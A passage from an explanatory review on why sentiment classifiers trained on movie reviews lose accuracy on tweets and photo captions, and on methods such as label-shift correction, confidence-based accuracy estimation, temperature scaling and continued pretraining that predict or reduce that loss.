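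Emoji cannot explain all of the transfer loss, however. Rizgelytė's code deletes every character that is not a letter, so none of her models, whether trained on IMDb reviews or tweets, received any emoji. The 17-point loss she measured with logistic regression must come from words alone. The code also removes "not" as too common to be useful, and it reduces the caption "10/10 😍" to nothing. This affects both models equally, so it lowers their accuracy without necessarily widening the gap between them.

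### Familiar words with a different polarity

Some words in the training data express a different sentiment in posts and captions. A critic who calls a thriller "dark, cold and haunting" is probably recommending it, while a guest who writes the same words under a photograph of a hotel room is not. *Shallow Domain Adaptive Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis* (K Sarma, Liang and Sethares, 2019) gives the example of "kill", which is more positive in writing about video games than in a news article. Slang also changes the sentiment of words, and Gosai and colleagues mention "sick" and "fire" as negative words that have become positive.

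A word-count model is especially likely to misread posts and captions because it gives each word one fixed weight, learned from reviews. An encoder can adjust for the surrounding words, but fine-tuning corrects it only on the senses that occur in reviews. If "sick" nearly always described violence or a tasteless joke in the training data, the encoder may still classify "sick view" as negative.

K Sarma and colleagues tested whether usage differs measurably between two groups on the same platform. They took 1,000 tweets each from liberal and conservative users, learned word vectors separately for the two groups, and aligned them in a common space. The shift of a word $w$ is the distance between its two vectors:

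$$\psi(w)=\lVert \mathbf{v}_{\text{liberal}}(w)-\mathbf{v}_{\text{conservative}}(w)\rVert_2$$

The groups shared 1,573 words, 74 of which were on an existing list of politically contested terms. If the shifts were unrelated to politics, about 9 of these terms should have been among the 200 words that moved furthest. At least 20 were, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries.

This is good evidence that the two groups used contested words in different contexts, but weaker evidence about sentiment, because a word's contexts can differ without the word changing from positive to negative. None of the experiments covered here measured how many of a movie-review model's errors on tweets come from words whose sentiment reverses, so their share of the drop in performance is unknown.

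### Deleting the film words

Another common explanation is that the model learns to rely on film-specific words. If positive reviews in the training data tend to mention the "director" and negative ones the "budget", the model will give those words weights that are useless for other kinds of text. If this explanation is right, removing such words should make the model more accurate on posts and captions.

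To try this, Rizgelytė asked ChatGPT for lists of words typical of each source, without showing it the data. The film list had 85 entries, including "plot", "actor", "screenplay" and "trailer". She deleted the listed words first from the training data alone, then from both the training and test data, and retrained all the models each time. For models trained on movie reviews and tested on tweets, accuracy changed as follows.

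| Training data and method | All words kept (%) | Deleted from training (%) | Deleted from both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, logistic regression on word counts | 62.5 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| IMDb, logistic regression on word2vec | 67.0 | 67.4 | 66.9 |
| IMDb, LSTM | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, logistic regression on word counts | 59.4 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, support vector machine on word2vec | 52.6 | 48.8 | 48.1 |

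(A support vector machine is another method that learns a weight for each feature.) The word-count models trained on IMDb recovered less than one point of a transfer loss of about 17 points, and one word2vec model lost more than 4 points. None of the before-and-after differences was statistically significant. Even the small gains may have little to do with film vocabulary, because the model keeps only 1,000 words, and deleting common ones makes room for others.

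The effect is small, probably because tweets rarely contain the deleted words. A misleading weight on "screenplay" doesn't affect how the model classifies a tweet without that word. The model seems to do poorly on tweets mainly because of what it didn't learn from reviews, and deleting words can't fix that.

Topic words do matter for some other pairs of datasets. Deleting the listed words from both datasets raised the accuracy of word2vec models trained on IMDb and tested on Spotify reviews from 65% to 73%. But the lists also include words that carry sentiment, such as "classic" on the film list, "disappointed" on the Amazon list and "thx" on the Twitter list, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of topic. Rizgelytė didn't test a pretrained encoder, and no word list can remove subtler associations, such as a habit of praising particular actors. Still, the results are evidence against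 the simple explanation that the models have learned sentiment well and film words merely interfere.

### Attitudes that no single word states

The post "Third coffee and it's only 9" contains no opinion word, but many readers would take it as a complaint. Understanding such posts depends more on knowledge of everyday life than on vocabulary.

In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) searched for sentences like this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five collections of reviews and ran it over sentences from Yelp. For half of their sample, they chose sentences where the model's label contradicted the reviewer's star rating, such as a sentence labelled positive in a one-star review. Five crowd workers then labelled each sentence. The model labelled "However there is a 2 hr seating time limit" positive, but three of the five workers called it negative. It labelled "I was very mistaken, it was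 much more!" negative, but four workers called it positive.

Overall, the workers' majority label differed from the model's for 47% of the sentences. This is far above the model's ordinary error rate because the researchers had selected sentences it was likely to get wrong. When they added these sentences to the training data for a second model, it reached a macro F1 of 0.81 on held-out ones, while an individual worker would score about 0.88. Much of the problem was therefore a shortage of suitable labelled examples.

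All of these sentences come from reviews, and the first model's training data included Yelp reviews, so implied attitudes cause errors even when the domain stays the same. They add to the transfer loss only if posts contain more of them than reviews do, or different kinds. That seems likely for captions, because their writers can rely on the picture to show what they mean, but Potts and colleagues did not study captions.

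Sarcasm is harder still because the words state the opposite of the writer's attitude. A classifier that takes "Great, another four-hour delay 🙃" literally will label it positive. Reviewers are sarcastic too, but a 230-word review usually makes the writer's opinion plain elsewhere, and a short post may not. Emoji don't reliably help. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* points out that most systems give each emoji one fixed score between −1 and +1, so a smiling face under a complaint makes the post look more positive. Sometimes only the picture reveals the sarcasm, and then no text model can detect it.

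### Length

The short length of posts doesn't fully explain why a model trained on reviews misreads them. Yuan and colleagues trained a T5 model on Amazon reviews, which average 72 words, and tested it on SST sentences and SemEval tweets. Both test sets average about 19 words and have three classes, but the model was 25 points more accurate on the SST sentences. Brevity could therefore explain some of the drop in accuracy from Amazon reviews to SST, but not the further drop to tweets. The model was nearly as accurate on Yelp reviews, which average 132 words, as on Amazon reviews, so extra length did little harm.

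The Vilnius results are consistent with this. Logistic regression trained on IMDb scored 65.1% on the Rotten Tomatoes excerpts, compared with 71.8% for the same method trained on excerpts, a transfer loss of 6.7 points. The loss on tweets was more than twice as large, at 17.4 points. Both tests involved a shift from long reviews to short texts, but the tweets also involved a shift away from the subject of films. The excerpt-trained model had far fewer training examples, so the 6.7 points is probably an underestimate.

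A mismatch in length can still reduce accuracy when a model moves from short texts to long ones. The DistilBERT model trained on SST-2's single sentences is about 11 points less accurate on IMDb's full reviews, even though both are about films. A full review may summarise a grim plot, praise the cast and then advise readers to skip the film, and training on single sentences doesn't teach a model to weigh these parts against each other. RoBERTa-large performs well despite the same change, though, so the problem seems specific to weaker models.

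Shortness also makes the other causes worse. Suppose a model recognises each opinion word with a probability of one half, independently of the rest. The chance that it recognises none of $n$ opinion words is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

If each sentiment word independently has a 50% chance of being unfamiliar to the model, the chance that all of them are unfamiliar is about 0.1% for a review with ten such words and 25% for a caption with two. A model can still classify a long text with many unfamiliar words because the writer repeats the opinion, but a short text often states it only once.

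### The neutral class

How much the missing neutral label costs depends on how many posts are neutral. In the SemEval test set that von Grünigen and colleagues used, 1,572 of the 3,813 tweets are positive, 601 are negative and 1,640 are neutral. If the model classifies a share $a$ of the positive and negative tweets correctly, its accuracy on the whole set is

$$\frac{1572+601}{3813}\times a\;\approx\;0.57\,a$$

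Because 43% of the tweets are neutral, even a perfect two-class model cannot exceed 57% accuracy. A model that gets 70% of the opinionated tweets right, which is typical of movie-review models, scores 40% overall, less than a program that answers "neutral" every time (43%). To beat that program, the two-class model would need to be right on more than 75% of the opinionated tweets, and many movie-review models are not.

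A model with only positive and negative classes also has a low macro F1, even if it labels every positive and negative tweet correctly. Suppose it splits the neutral tweets evenly between the two classes. Its recall is perfect for both, but the neutral tweets lower its precision to 66% for positive and 42% for negative, the smaller class. With an F1 of zero for the neutral class, its macro F1 is 0.46. Anyone using this model to count complaints would find more than twice as many as there are.

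Treating uncertain predictions as neutral is unreliable. A probability near 50% can mean that a text mixes praise and blame or that its words are unfamiliar to the model. Two-class training also doesn't teach a model to be uncertain about text that expresses no opinion.

Training on three classes removes the 57% ceiling but introduces a less visible problem, because "neutral" means different things in different collections. Review collections usually take their neutral examples from three-star reviews, which might say something like "Strong acting, but the story drags." A model trained on these examples learns to look for balanced opinions, which is little help with an announcement that expresses no opinion, such as "Doors open at 7, see you there."

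Potts and colleagues measured how varied the neutral class can be by having crowd workers relabel the SST validation sentences, this time with separate options for "no sentiment" and "mixed sentiment". In the table below, the columns are the original SST labels and the rows are the new majority labels.

| New label | SST positive | SST negative | SST neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 367 | 2 | 64 |
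| Negative | 5 | 359 | 57 |
| No sentiment | 23 | 8 | 44 |
| Mixed | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| No majority | 15 | 24 | 25 |

The new labels match the old ones for 83% of the positive sentences and 84% of the negative ones. Of the 229 neutral sentences, the new workers labeled only 44 (19%) as having no sentiment and more than half as positive or negative. SST's neutral label comes from the middle of a slider, where raters can also put sentences that are mixed or that they are unsure about.

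Models have trouble with the neutral category even on reviews. The first model that Potts and colleagues trained had F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.91 for the positive and negative classes of SST, Yelp and Amazon, but only 0.44 to 0.59 for neutral. When they fine-tuned it further on sentences labeled under their stricter definition of neutral, its score on the new neutral class rose steadily and its scores on the old ones fell sharply. Concept shift is a better term for this than label shift, the explanation Potts and colleagues give, because the same sentence can deserve a different label under each definition, so more data labeled under the old one would not fix the problem.

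Tweets labelled neutral are also a mixed group. When SemEval's 2017 annotators disagreed, the organisers averaged their grades, so a tweet that some people found positive and others negative could end up as neutral. Still, differing definitions of neutral are a plausible reason why T5 did badly on tweets after training on Amazon's three-star reviews. We can't tell from its overall accuracy how many of the errors involved the neutral class.

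### New slang and events

A classifier can't learn usage that is newer than its training data. "She ate and left no crumbs" is now high praise for an outfit, but it would have puzzled a reader in 2011, when the IMDb corpus appeared. Events also change the feelings attached to existing words. Before 2020, "positive test" mostly suggested exams or pregnancy, but since then it has often meant a COVID-19 infection.

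Comparing posts from different years doesn't isolate the effect of time if the topics or labelling rules also change. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) therefore holds everything in its experiments fixed except the date, using three large collections of user-written text that span long periods. It notes that earlier studies found declines in performance on sentiment classification and several related tasks but didn't examine when or why they occur.

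LongEval, a shared task at the European evaluation conference CLEF, took up the same question in 2023. As Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab*, explain, one of its two parts asked teams to label texts from different points in time as positive or negative. The training data came from TM-Senti, a collection of tweets. LongEval used two measures, the score itself and the relative drop from a test set of the same period as the training data:

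$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{S_{\text{same period}}-S_{\text{later}}}{S_{\text{same period}}}$$

A system whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.72 has a relative drop of 10%. The second measure is needed because a poor system can be very stable. Only four of the 25 teams that registered for the sentiment part participated, so the task compared few approaches. Medina-Alias and Şimşek at the University of Bath, who submitted one of the entries, point out that regular retraining helps only as long as someone keeps labelling new posts.

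Performance does not necessarily decline over time. *Extended overview of the CLEF 2024 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Borkakoty and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that neural systems, particularly those built like BERT, are not always very sensitive to changes in a corpus.

Sudden events seem to be more disruptive. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) tracked the accuracy of pretrained models on 12,279 social-media posts about major events, without retraining them. The largest drops were 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and 15.6% on posts about an election. Events change topics and the balance of opinion as well as vocabulary, so these figures don't measure the effect of new wording alone.

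Movie-review models are trained on text that is unusually old compared with the posts they classify. Pang and Lee published the excerpts behind SST-2 in 2005, so a model trained on them in 2026 learns sentiment from writing more than twenty years old. Its pretraining text is newer but has no sentiment labels. Many of the standard tests use tweets from the 2010s, which are closer in time to the reviews than today's posts are, so these tests may understate how much accuracy such a model loses on current slang.

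## Can the loss be predicted or reduced without retraining?

Unlabelled posts can be used to roughly predict a classifier's accuracy, but no method works for every kind of shift. Adjusting the model's scores reduces the loss when the main change is in the proportions of positive and negative posts, but does little when the model can't tell the two apart. Most of the tests below use product reviews, a few use tweets or Reddit comments, and none uses social-media photo captions.

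### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often a two-class model can be wrong in a new domain. For a classifier $h$ with error rate $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the source and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on the target:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda$$

$H$ is the set of classifiers that the learning method could produce, such as every possible weighting of 1,000 words. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ compares how often two of these classifiers disagree on source texts with how often they disagree on target texts. It is twice the largest difference that any pair produces. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so unlabelled text is enough in principle to estimate the divergence.

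The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in $H$ can achieve. Concept shift makes it large, because no classifier can be right in both domains about a text whose correct label differs between them. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from both domains.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier with the smallest total error. Whenever $h$ mislabels a post, either $h^*$ mislabels it too or the two disagree, so the target error of $h$ is at most that of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement on posts. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on reviews by at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$. They can disagree on a review only if one of them mislabels it, so their rate of disagreement on reviews is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

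For movie reviews and tweets, $\lambda$ seems to be moderate. SiEBERT mislabels 4% of IMDb reviews and 11.5% of Nakov's tweets, so for an encoder of its type $\lambda$ is at most about 0.155. The divergence is the real obstacle, because nobody can compute it exactly for most models. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper, use a substitute that researchers now call the proxy A-distance. A program learns to tell source texts from target texts, and its error rate $e$ gives the distance:

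$$\hat d_A=2(1-2e)$$

A program that guesses at random whether a text is a review or a tweet has an error rate of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0, while one that is never wrong gives a distance of 2. If 2% of its answers are wrong, the distance is 1.92, and half of that is 0.96. With a source error of 9%, the bound on the target error is then 105% even before adding $\lambda$, so it doesn't limit the target error at all. With $\lambda$ at 0.155, the bound guarantees a target error below 50% only if the program confuses reviews with tweets more than 37% of the time. This is very unlikely, because hashtags and @-names alone identify many tweets.

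Even a small distance wouldn't guarantee low error on the target domain, because the proxy can only underestimate the divergence, and the bound holds only if the figure used is at least as large as the true divergence. The 2010 paper therefore uses the distance to compare source domains rather than to calculate error rates. With Amazon clothing reviews as the target, models trained on more distant product categories made more errors.

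The distance can also mislead when used to compare feature sets. In *Analysis of Representations*, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label parts of speech in financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the distance was 1.796 and the error 25%. Compressing the features at random cut the distance to 0.223 but raised the error to 56%, because it discarded information the task needed. A method that preserved this information had a similar distance, 0.211, but an error of 22%. The adversarial training methods that this bound inspired also risk making domains look alike by discarding useful information.

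### Similar subjects, different accuracy

A simpler approach is to measure how similar two collections are in meaning and predict a smaller loss when they are closer. Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, an encoder trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. They averaged the vectors in each collection, then multiplied the cosine of the angle between the two averages by 100. The table shows each collection's similarity to Amazon reviews and the accuracy of their Amazon-trained T5 model on that collection.

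| Test data | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 | 2 |
| DynaSent sentences | 57.3 | 47.4 | 3 |
| Yelp reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 | 3 |
| IMDb movie reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 | 2 |
| SST movie sentences | 33.7 | 75.2 | 3 |
| SemEval tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 | 3 |

DynaSent is closer to Amazon than IMDb is, yet the model scores 47% on DynaSent and 93% on IMDb. This comparison is a little unfair because IMDb has no neutral class. Yelp is a better comparison because it has three classes, as DynaSent does. Yelp and DynaSent are also very close, with a similarity of 89, but the model is 42 points more accurate on Yelp.

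An averaged vector mostly reflects a collection's topic, so the similarity score doesn't measure how hard its sentences are to classify. Many DynaSent sentences are about restaurants, as many Yelp reviews are, but DynaSent's developers selected or commissioned sentences that sentiment models tend to get wrong.

DynaSent is the only serious exception. The rank correlation between similarity and accuracy is 0.37 over all six collections and 0.90 without DynaSent. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.) Five or six collections are too few for a firm conclusion, but low similarity looks like a reasonable warning sign. High similarity is weaker evidence that a model is safe to use, particularly on captions, which may share a subject with the training data but leave most of the attitude unstated.

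Accuracy on the source data is useful for choosing between versions of the same model. When Yuan and colleagues varied a model's size, training time and amount of training data, its accuracy on the other sentiment datasets rose roughly linearly with its accuracy on Amazon, but by a smaller amount. However, estimating this relationship for a new dataset requires labels from that dataset.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

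Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, tried to predict the fall in accuracy. They took reviews from 21 Amazon categories, Yelp and IMDb, trained an LSTM-based classifier on each of the 23 domains and tested it on the other 22, which gave 506 combinations. For each combination, they computed several signals that need no labels from the target domain. They fitted a straight line relating a signal to the measured falls in labelled domains, then used the line to predict the fall in a new domain.

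One signal Elsahar and Gallé used to predict the loss was the drop in the model's average confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label. For another, they trained a second classifier on the first one's labels for the target texts and tested it on the source, where it should do badly if those labels are poor. They also computed the proxy A-distance, both from the texts themselves and from the vectors inside the sentiment model.

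| Signal | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict the average fall) | 5.2 | 12.8 |
| Accuracy of the second classifier | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Drop in confidence | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Drop in confidence, after calibration | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Proxy A-distance, from texts | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Proxy A-distance, from internal vectors | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Every signal roughly halved the average error, and labelled sets from as few as three other domains were enough for a usable prediction. The A-distance was the most accurate, but it failed when the domains differed in a way unrelated to sentiment. Elsahar and Gallé tested this by adding one meaningless tag to the start of every source text and a different one to the start of every target text, which made the domains trivial to tell apart. The text-based distance then predicted no better than assuming the average fall, and the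 version based on internal vectors did slightly worse. The calibrated confidence signal still had an average error of only 2.8 points.

Hashtags, @-names and links act much like those tags, so confidence is probably the safer signal for social-media posts. However, all 23 domains were reviews, so using a line fitted to losses between kinds of review to predict the loss on tweets would be a large extrapolation.

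Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a model's accuracy on a new domain using labelled data only from the source domain. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg and colleagues (2022) take labelled source texts that the model has not trained on and choose a confidence threshold so that the share of texts below it equals the model's error rate. For example, if a model is wrong on 10% of held-out reviews and 10% of its predictions on them have a confidence below 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If 30% of its predictions on a set of posts fall below that threshold, ATC estimates 70% accuracy on the posts.

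There are several ways to turn a model's probabilities into a confidence score, such as taking the highest probability or measuring how unevenly the probabilities are spread. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues) proves that with two classes the common scores all give the same ATC estimate, because they rank the predictions in the same order. With three classes the estimates can differ, and the paper recommends using the highest probability.

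ATC's estimates were off by an average of 1.6 points for Amazon reviews and about 7 for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The errors were larger when the target data contained subgroups missing from the training data, a situation closer to moving from movie reviews to tweets. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can be right for every shift, because the same unlabelled posts could have different correct labels. For example, if annotators judge a caption together with its photograph instead of by itself, the model's accuracy may change while its confidence scores stay the same.

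Confidence is least dependable in older models. Hendrycks and colleagues tested models trained on SST-2 on newsgroup posts, news sentences and descriptions of photographs. The models without pretraining were often more confident on this material than on movie-review sentences, so a confidence-based method would have predicted a rise in accuracy. RoBERTa was usually less confident on unfamiliar text, but its confidence scores for familiar and unfamiliar text overlapped considerably.

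*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence stops tracking accuracy reliably under shift, and that agreement between models can rise even when their predictions are consistently wrong. Its estimator, FRAP, adds predictions from a foundation model (a general model trained on large and varied data) and generally estimates accuracy better than earlier methods. However, someone who trusts the foundation model enough to use it this way could also use it to classify the posts directly.

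The estimates may also be too optimistic. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used altered mathematics problems to test a standard method that corrects only for observable differences between domains. The method predicted higher scores than the models achieved, and the error was larger when the logic of the problems had changed than when only surface details, such as the numbers, had. New slang would be a surface change, whereas sarcasm that depends on a picture would not, but this is only an analogy because the study didn't include sentiment.

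### Ranking errors and threshold errors

A two-class model labels a post positive when its score is above a threshold, normally 0.5. If every positive tweet scored between 0.3 and 0.4 and every negative one between 0.1 and 0.2, the model would label them all negative, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 would correct every mistake. If positive and negative tweets had the same distribution of scores, no threshold would help. AUC measures how well the scores separate the two classes. It is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

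The online demonstration *undertow* applies this distinction to four sentiment corpora of movie and commercial text. It trains the same kind of model on 6,000 reviews from each corpus, tests it on the other three, and finds the threshold that works best on each. It counts the accuracy recovered by the new threshold as threshold error and the remaining loss as ranking error. Finding the best threshold requires target labels, so the recovered accuracy is the most that moving the threshold can achieve. DistilBERT features improved accuracy over word counts by 1.1 points when the training and test text came from the same corpus, and by 3.5 points when they came from different ones.

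A new threshold can also restore precision, but the system may then skip most items. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) studied a system that accepts a model's answer to a question only if its score exceeds 0.5. On familiar datasets 95% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 88% on six new ones. A new threshold, chosen using the correct answers, restored the 95%, but the system then accepted only 21% of answers, compared with 62% on familiar data. The new questions were also harder, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of scores being worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In sentiment analysis, skipping uncertain posts can also bias the overall result. If complaints are sarcastic more often than praise is, and sarcastic posts are more likely to be skipped, the remaining posts will look too positive.

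### Correcting for changed class proportions

Label shift changes only the class proportions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given a text is proportional to the class's share of the data times the probability of that text within the class. Only the share has changed, so dividing by the old share and multiplying by the new one corrects the model's score. If $s$ is the probability the model gives to "positive", and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the shares of positive items in the source and the target, then:

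$$s'=\frac{s\,\dfrac{\pi_T}{\pi_S}}{s\,\dfrac{\pi_T}{\pi_S}+(1-s)\,\dfrac{1-\pi_T}{1-\pi_S}}$$

Suppose 50% of the training reviews and 80% of the posts are positive, and the model gives a post a score of 0.40. The positive side becomes 0.40 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.64, and the negative side 0.60 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.24. The corrected score is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.24), or about 0.73, so the label changes from negative to positive. Applying the formula to every post has the same effect on the labels as lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20.

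The correction can be just as large in the other direction. In Mejova and Srinivasan's data, 77% of reviews but only 36% of tweets were positive. Correcting for those proportions lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.40, and a tweet needs an original score of about 0.86 to count as positive.

The formula requires the share of positive posts, which is often the very thing people want to find out. Garg and colleagues refer to estimation methods from Saerens's group (2002) and Lipton's group (2018). The simplest approach uses the model's known error rates. If a model labels a share $r$ of positive reviews and a share $f$ of negative reviews as positive, and it labels a share $q$ of the posts positive, then:

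$$q=r\,\pi_T+f\,(1-\pi_T)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_T=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

With $r$ = 0.9, $f$ = 0.1 and 74% of the posts labelled positive, the estimate is 0.64/0.8, or 80%. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) builds on the same ratio of new to old class shares to estimate other properties of an unlabelled population.

This estimate goes wrong when the wording has changed too, because $r$ and $f$ are then different on posts. Suppose half of the posts are positive, but the model misses so much sarcasm that it labels half of the negative ones positive. It labels 70% of all posts positive, and the formula then estimates that 75% are positive. The correction lowers the threshold to 0.25, so the model labels even more negative posts positive. The formula also can't add a neutral class that was missing from the training data. Since movie reviews and posts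 differ in wording as well as in class proportions, correcting without any labels is risky.

Having some labelled examples makes a similar adjustment possible without assuming that the wording is unchanged. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) used 400 labelled examples to fit a constant for each class, then added these constants to a general model's scores without retraining it. On TB-Dense, which tests the ordering of events in a text, the score rose from 54.3 to 60.0. The adjustment helped on tasks where the model's scores reflected the wrong class proportions.

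### Temperature scaling compared with fine-tuning

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other confidence levels. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight. Temperature scaling reduces this error by dividing all of a model's scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. With $T$ = 4, for example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 become 48%, 29% and 23% instead of 84%, 11% and 4%. This lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change which label scores highest, so temperature scaling can't correct wrong labels.

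Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, compared temperature scaling with fine-tuning on the same labelled posts. They trained four encoders to classify posts as normal, depression, anxiety or stress, and tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. AUC fell from about 0.98 on the original data to between 0.64 and 0.70 on Reddit and about 0.60 on Twitter, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 50 percentage points.

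They then used 625 labelled Reddit comments and 286 labelled tweets in two ways. Choosing a temperature for each platform cut the average calibration error from 0.364 to 0.044 and left AUC almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the same posts raised AUC by 0.216 on average and removed most of the calibration error, leaving an average of about 0.07. Temperature scaling is therefore a poor use of labelled posts when the predicted labels need to improve and the model can be retrained. It makes sense when the predicted labels are good enough and only the probabilities are wrong.

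The size of the fine-tuning gain is uncertain. Pall and Yadav ran the experiment once per model and platform, and one result, an AUC of 0.961 after training on 286 tweets, is suspiciously high. Without it, the average gain is 0.197. One of the four encoders had already been trained on the Reddit collection. The researchers also converted the test posts' emotion labels into mental-health categories, such as anger into stress, so some of the gain may come from learning this labelling rule instead of the platform's language. Merging the categories into normal and not normal didn't remove the original loss, though, so the finer distinctions can't fully explain it.

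### Labelling a few hundred posts

The most dependable way to find out how accurate a model is on new posts is to label a random sample of them. If the model is right on a share $a$ of $n$ posts, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a classifier's accuracy is 75%, an estimate from 300 labelled posts has a 95% margin of error of 4.9 percentage points either way. The margin is 8.5 points with 100 posts and 2.5 with 1,200. The average error with 300 posts is about 2 points, similar to that of the best label-free predictions that Elsahar and Gallé obtained between kinds of review. Unlike the error of those predictions, it doesn't depend on the kind of shift. The sample must be random, and the labels must cover whichever part of the post the user cares about.

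A sample of 300 posts gives imprecise estimates for a rare class. If 16% are negative, the sample contains 48 negative posts, and a recall of 75% on them has a margin of error of about 12 points. Someone who mainly wants to find complaints should label more posts. Anyone who uses the sample to choose a threshold should measure accuracy on different posts, because the threshold will partly fit chance patterns in the sample.

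Unlabelled posts can improve the estimates made from a small labelled sample. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) introduces SSME, which uses both kinds of data to estimate how well several classifiers perform. The paper also describes a related technique, prediction-powered inference, which uses labelled items to remove the bias from an estimate based on a model's predictions. Suppose a classifier labels 70% of 50,000 posts positive. In a random sample of 300 of those posts, it labels 71% positive, while annotators label 59% positive. Subtracting this 12-point overstatement from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 58% for all 50,000 posts.

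## Which methods help when the posts have no labels?

Unlabelled posts can improve a review-trained classifier, but usually only slightly, and they sometimes make it worse. The safest method is to train an encoder to predict hidden words in posts before fine-tuning it on labelled reviews. Methods that train the model to represent reviews and posts similarly often have no effect, and training a model on its own predictions can make it worse. Some of the best-controlled tests on posts concern hate speech or crisis tweets rather than sentiment, and none uses photo captions.

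### Linking new words to familiar ones

Much of this work goes back to structural correspondence learning, which Blitzer's group introduced in 2006 and applied to product reviews a year later. Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2018) explain in *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* that the method starts from pivots, words such as "good" and "terrible" that signal the same sentiment in both domains. For each pivot, it trains a small classifier to predict whether the pivot appears in a text from the other words there. This training needs no sentiment labels because the pivot's presence can be checked in the text itself.

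The classifier then treats words that predict the same pivots similarly. "Well-written" in book reviews and "reliable" in electronics reviews both tend to appear with "good", so a sentiment classifier can use what it learns about one to interpret the other. In the same way, it could give "slaps" some of the weight of "great" if enough posts contain both.

Barnes and colleagues tested a neural version of this method and a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a text from a damaged copy and so produces extra features for the classifier. They trained on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, and tested on non-neutral tweets from two rounds of SemEval.

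Their own method, embedding projection, keeps separate word vectors for reviews and tweets and learns two matrices, $M$ and $M'$, that move them into a common space. Training minimises

$$J=\alpha\,H+(1-\alpha)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \mathbf s_iM-\mathbf t_iM'\rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the error of the sentiment predictions on labelled reviews, and $\mathbf s_i$ and $\mathbf t_i$ are the vectors of the same word in reviews and in tweets. The sum covers the 20,000 most common words, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two goals. To classify a tweet, the program averages its word vectors, multiplies by $M'$ and applies the classifier trained on reviews.

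The table shows averages over all the pairs in each test.

| Method | Reviews to other reviews (accuracy, %) | Reviews to tweets (macro F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.1 | 59.0 |
| Neural structural correspondence learning | 78.1 | 59.4 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 76.0 | 49.9 |
| Embedding projection | 74.5 | 65.4 |

The two older methods helped when both domains were reviews but not on tweets, where the autoencoder lowered the score by 9 points. Only embedding projection clearly helped on tweets. With DVD reviews as the source, the closest source here to movie reviews, it gained 5.6 points on one set of tweets and 2.9 on the other. Barnes and colleagues argue that the older methods discard features specific to one domain, which does more harm when the domains have little in common.

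The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, though, because the projection method also used word vectors learned from nearly 8 million words of tweets, while the unadapted model used plain word counts. Some of the 6-point gain may come from the vectors.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining repeats an encoder's original exercise, filling in hidden words, on posts. The program hides about 15% of the words and word fragments. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, the loss is

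$$\mathcal L_{\text{MLM}}=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\log P(x_i\mid \text{visible text})$$

Suppose the program hides "slaps" in "ngl this view slaps 😍". At first the network gives that word a low probability. Training raises the probability and, over many posts, gives "slaps" a vector like those of other words that fit the same gap, such as "rocks". Researchers then fine-tune the network on labelled reviews, which remain its only evidence of what counts as positive. The posts help indirectly, because the network learns from them how people use words.

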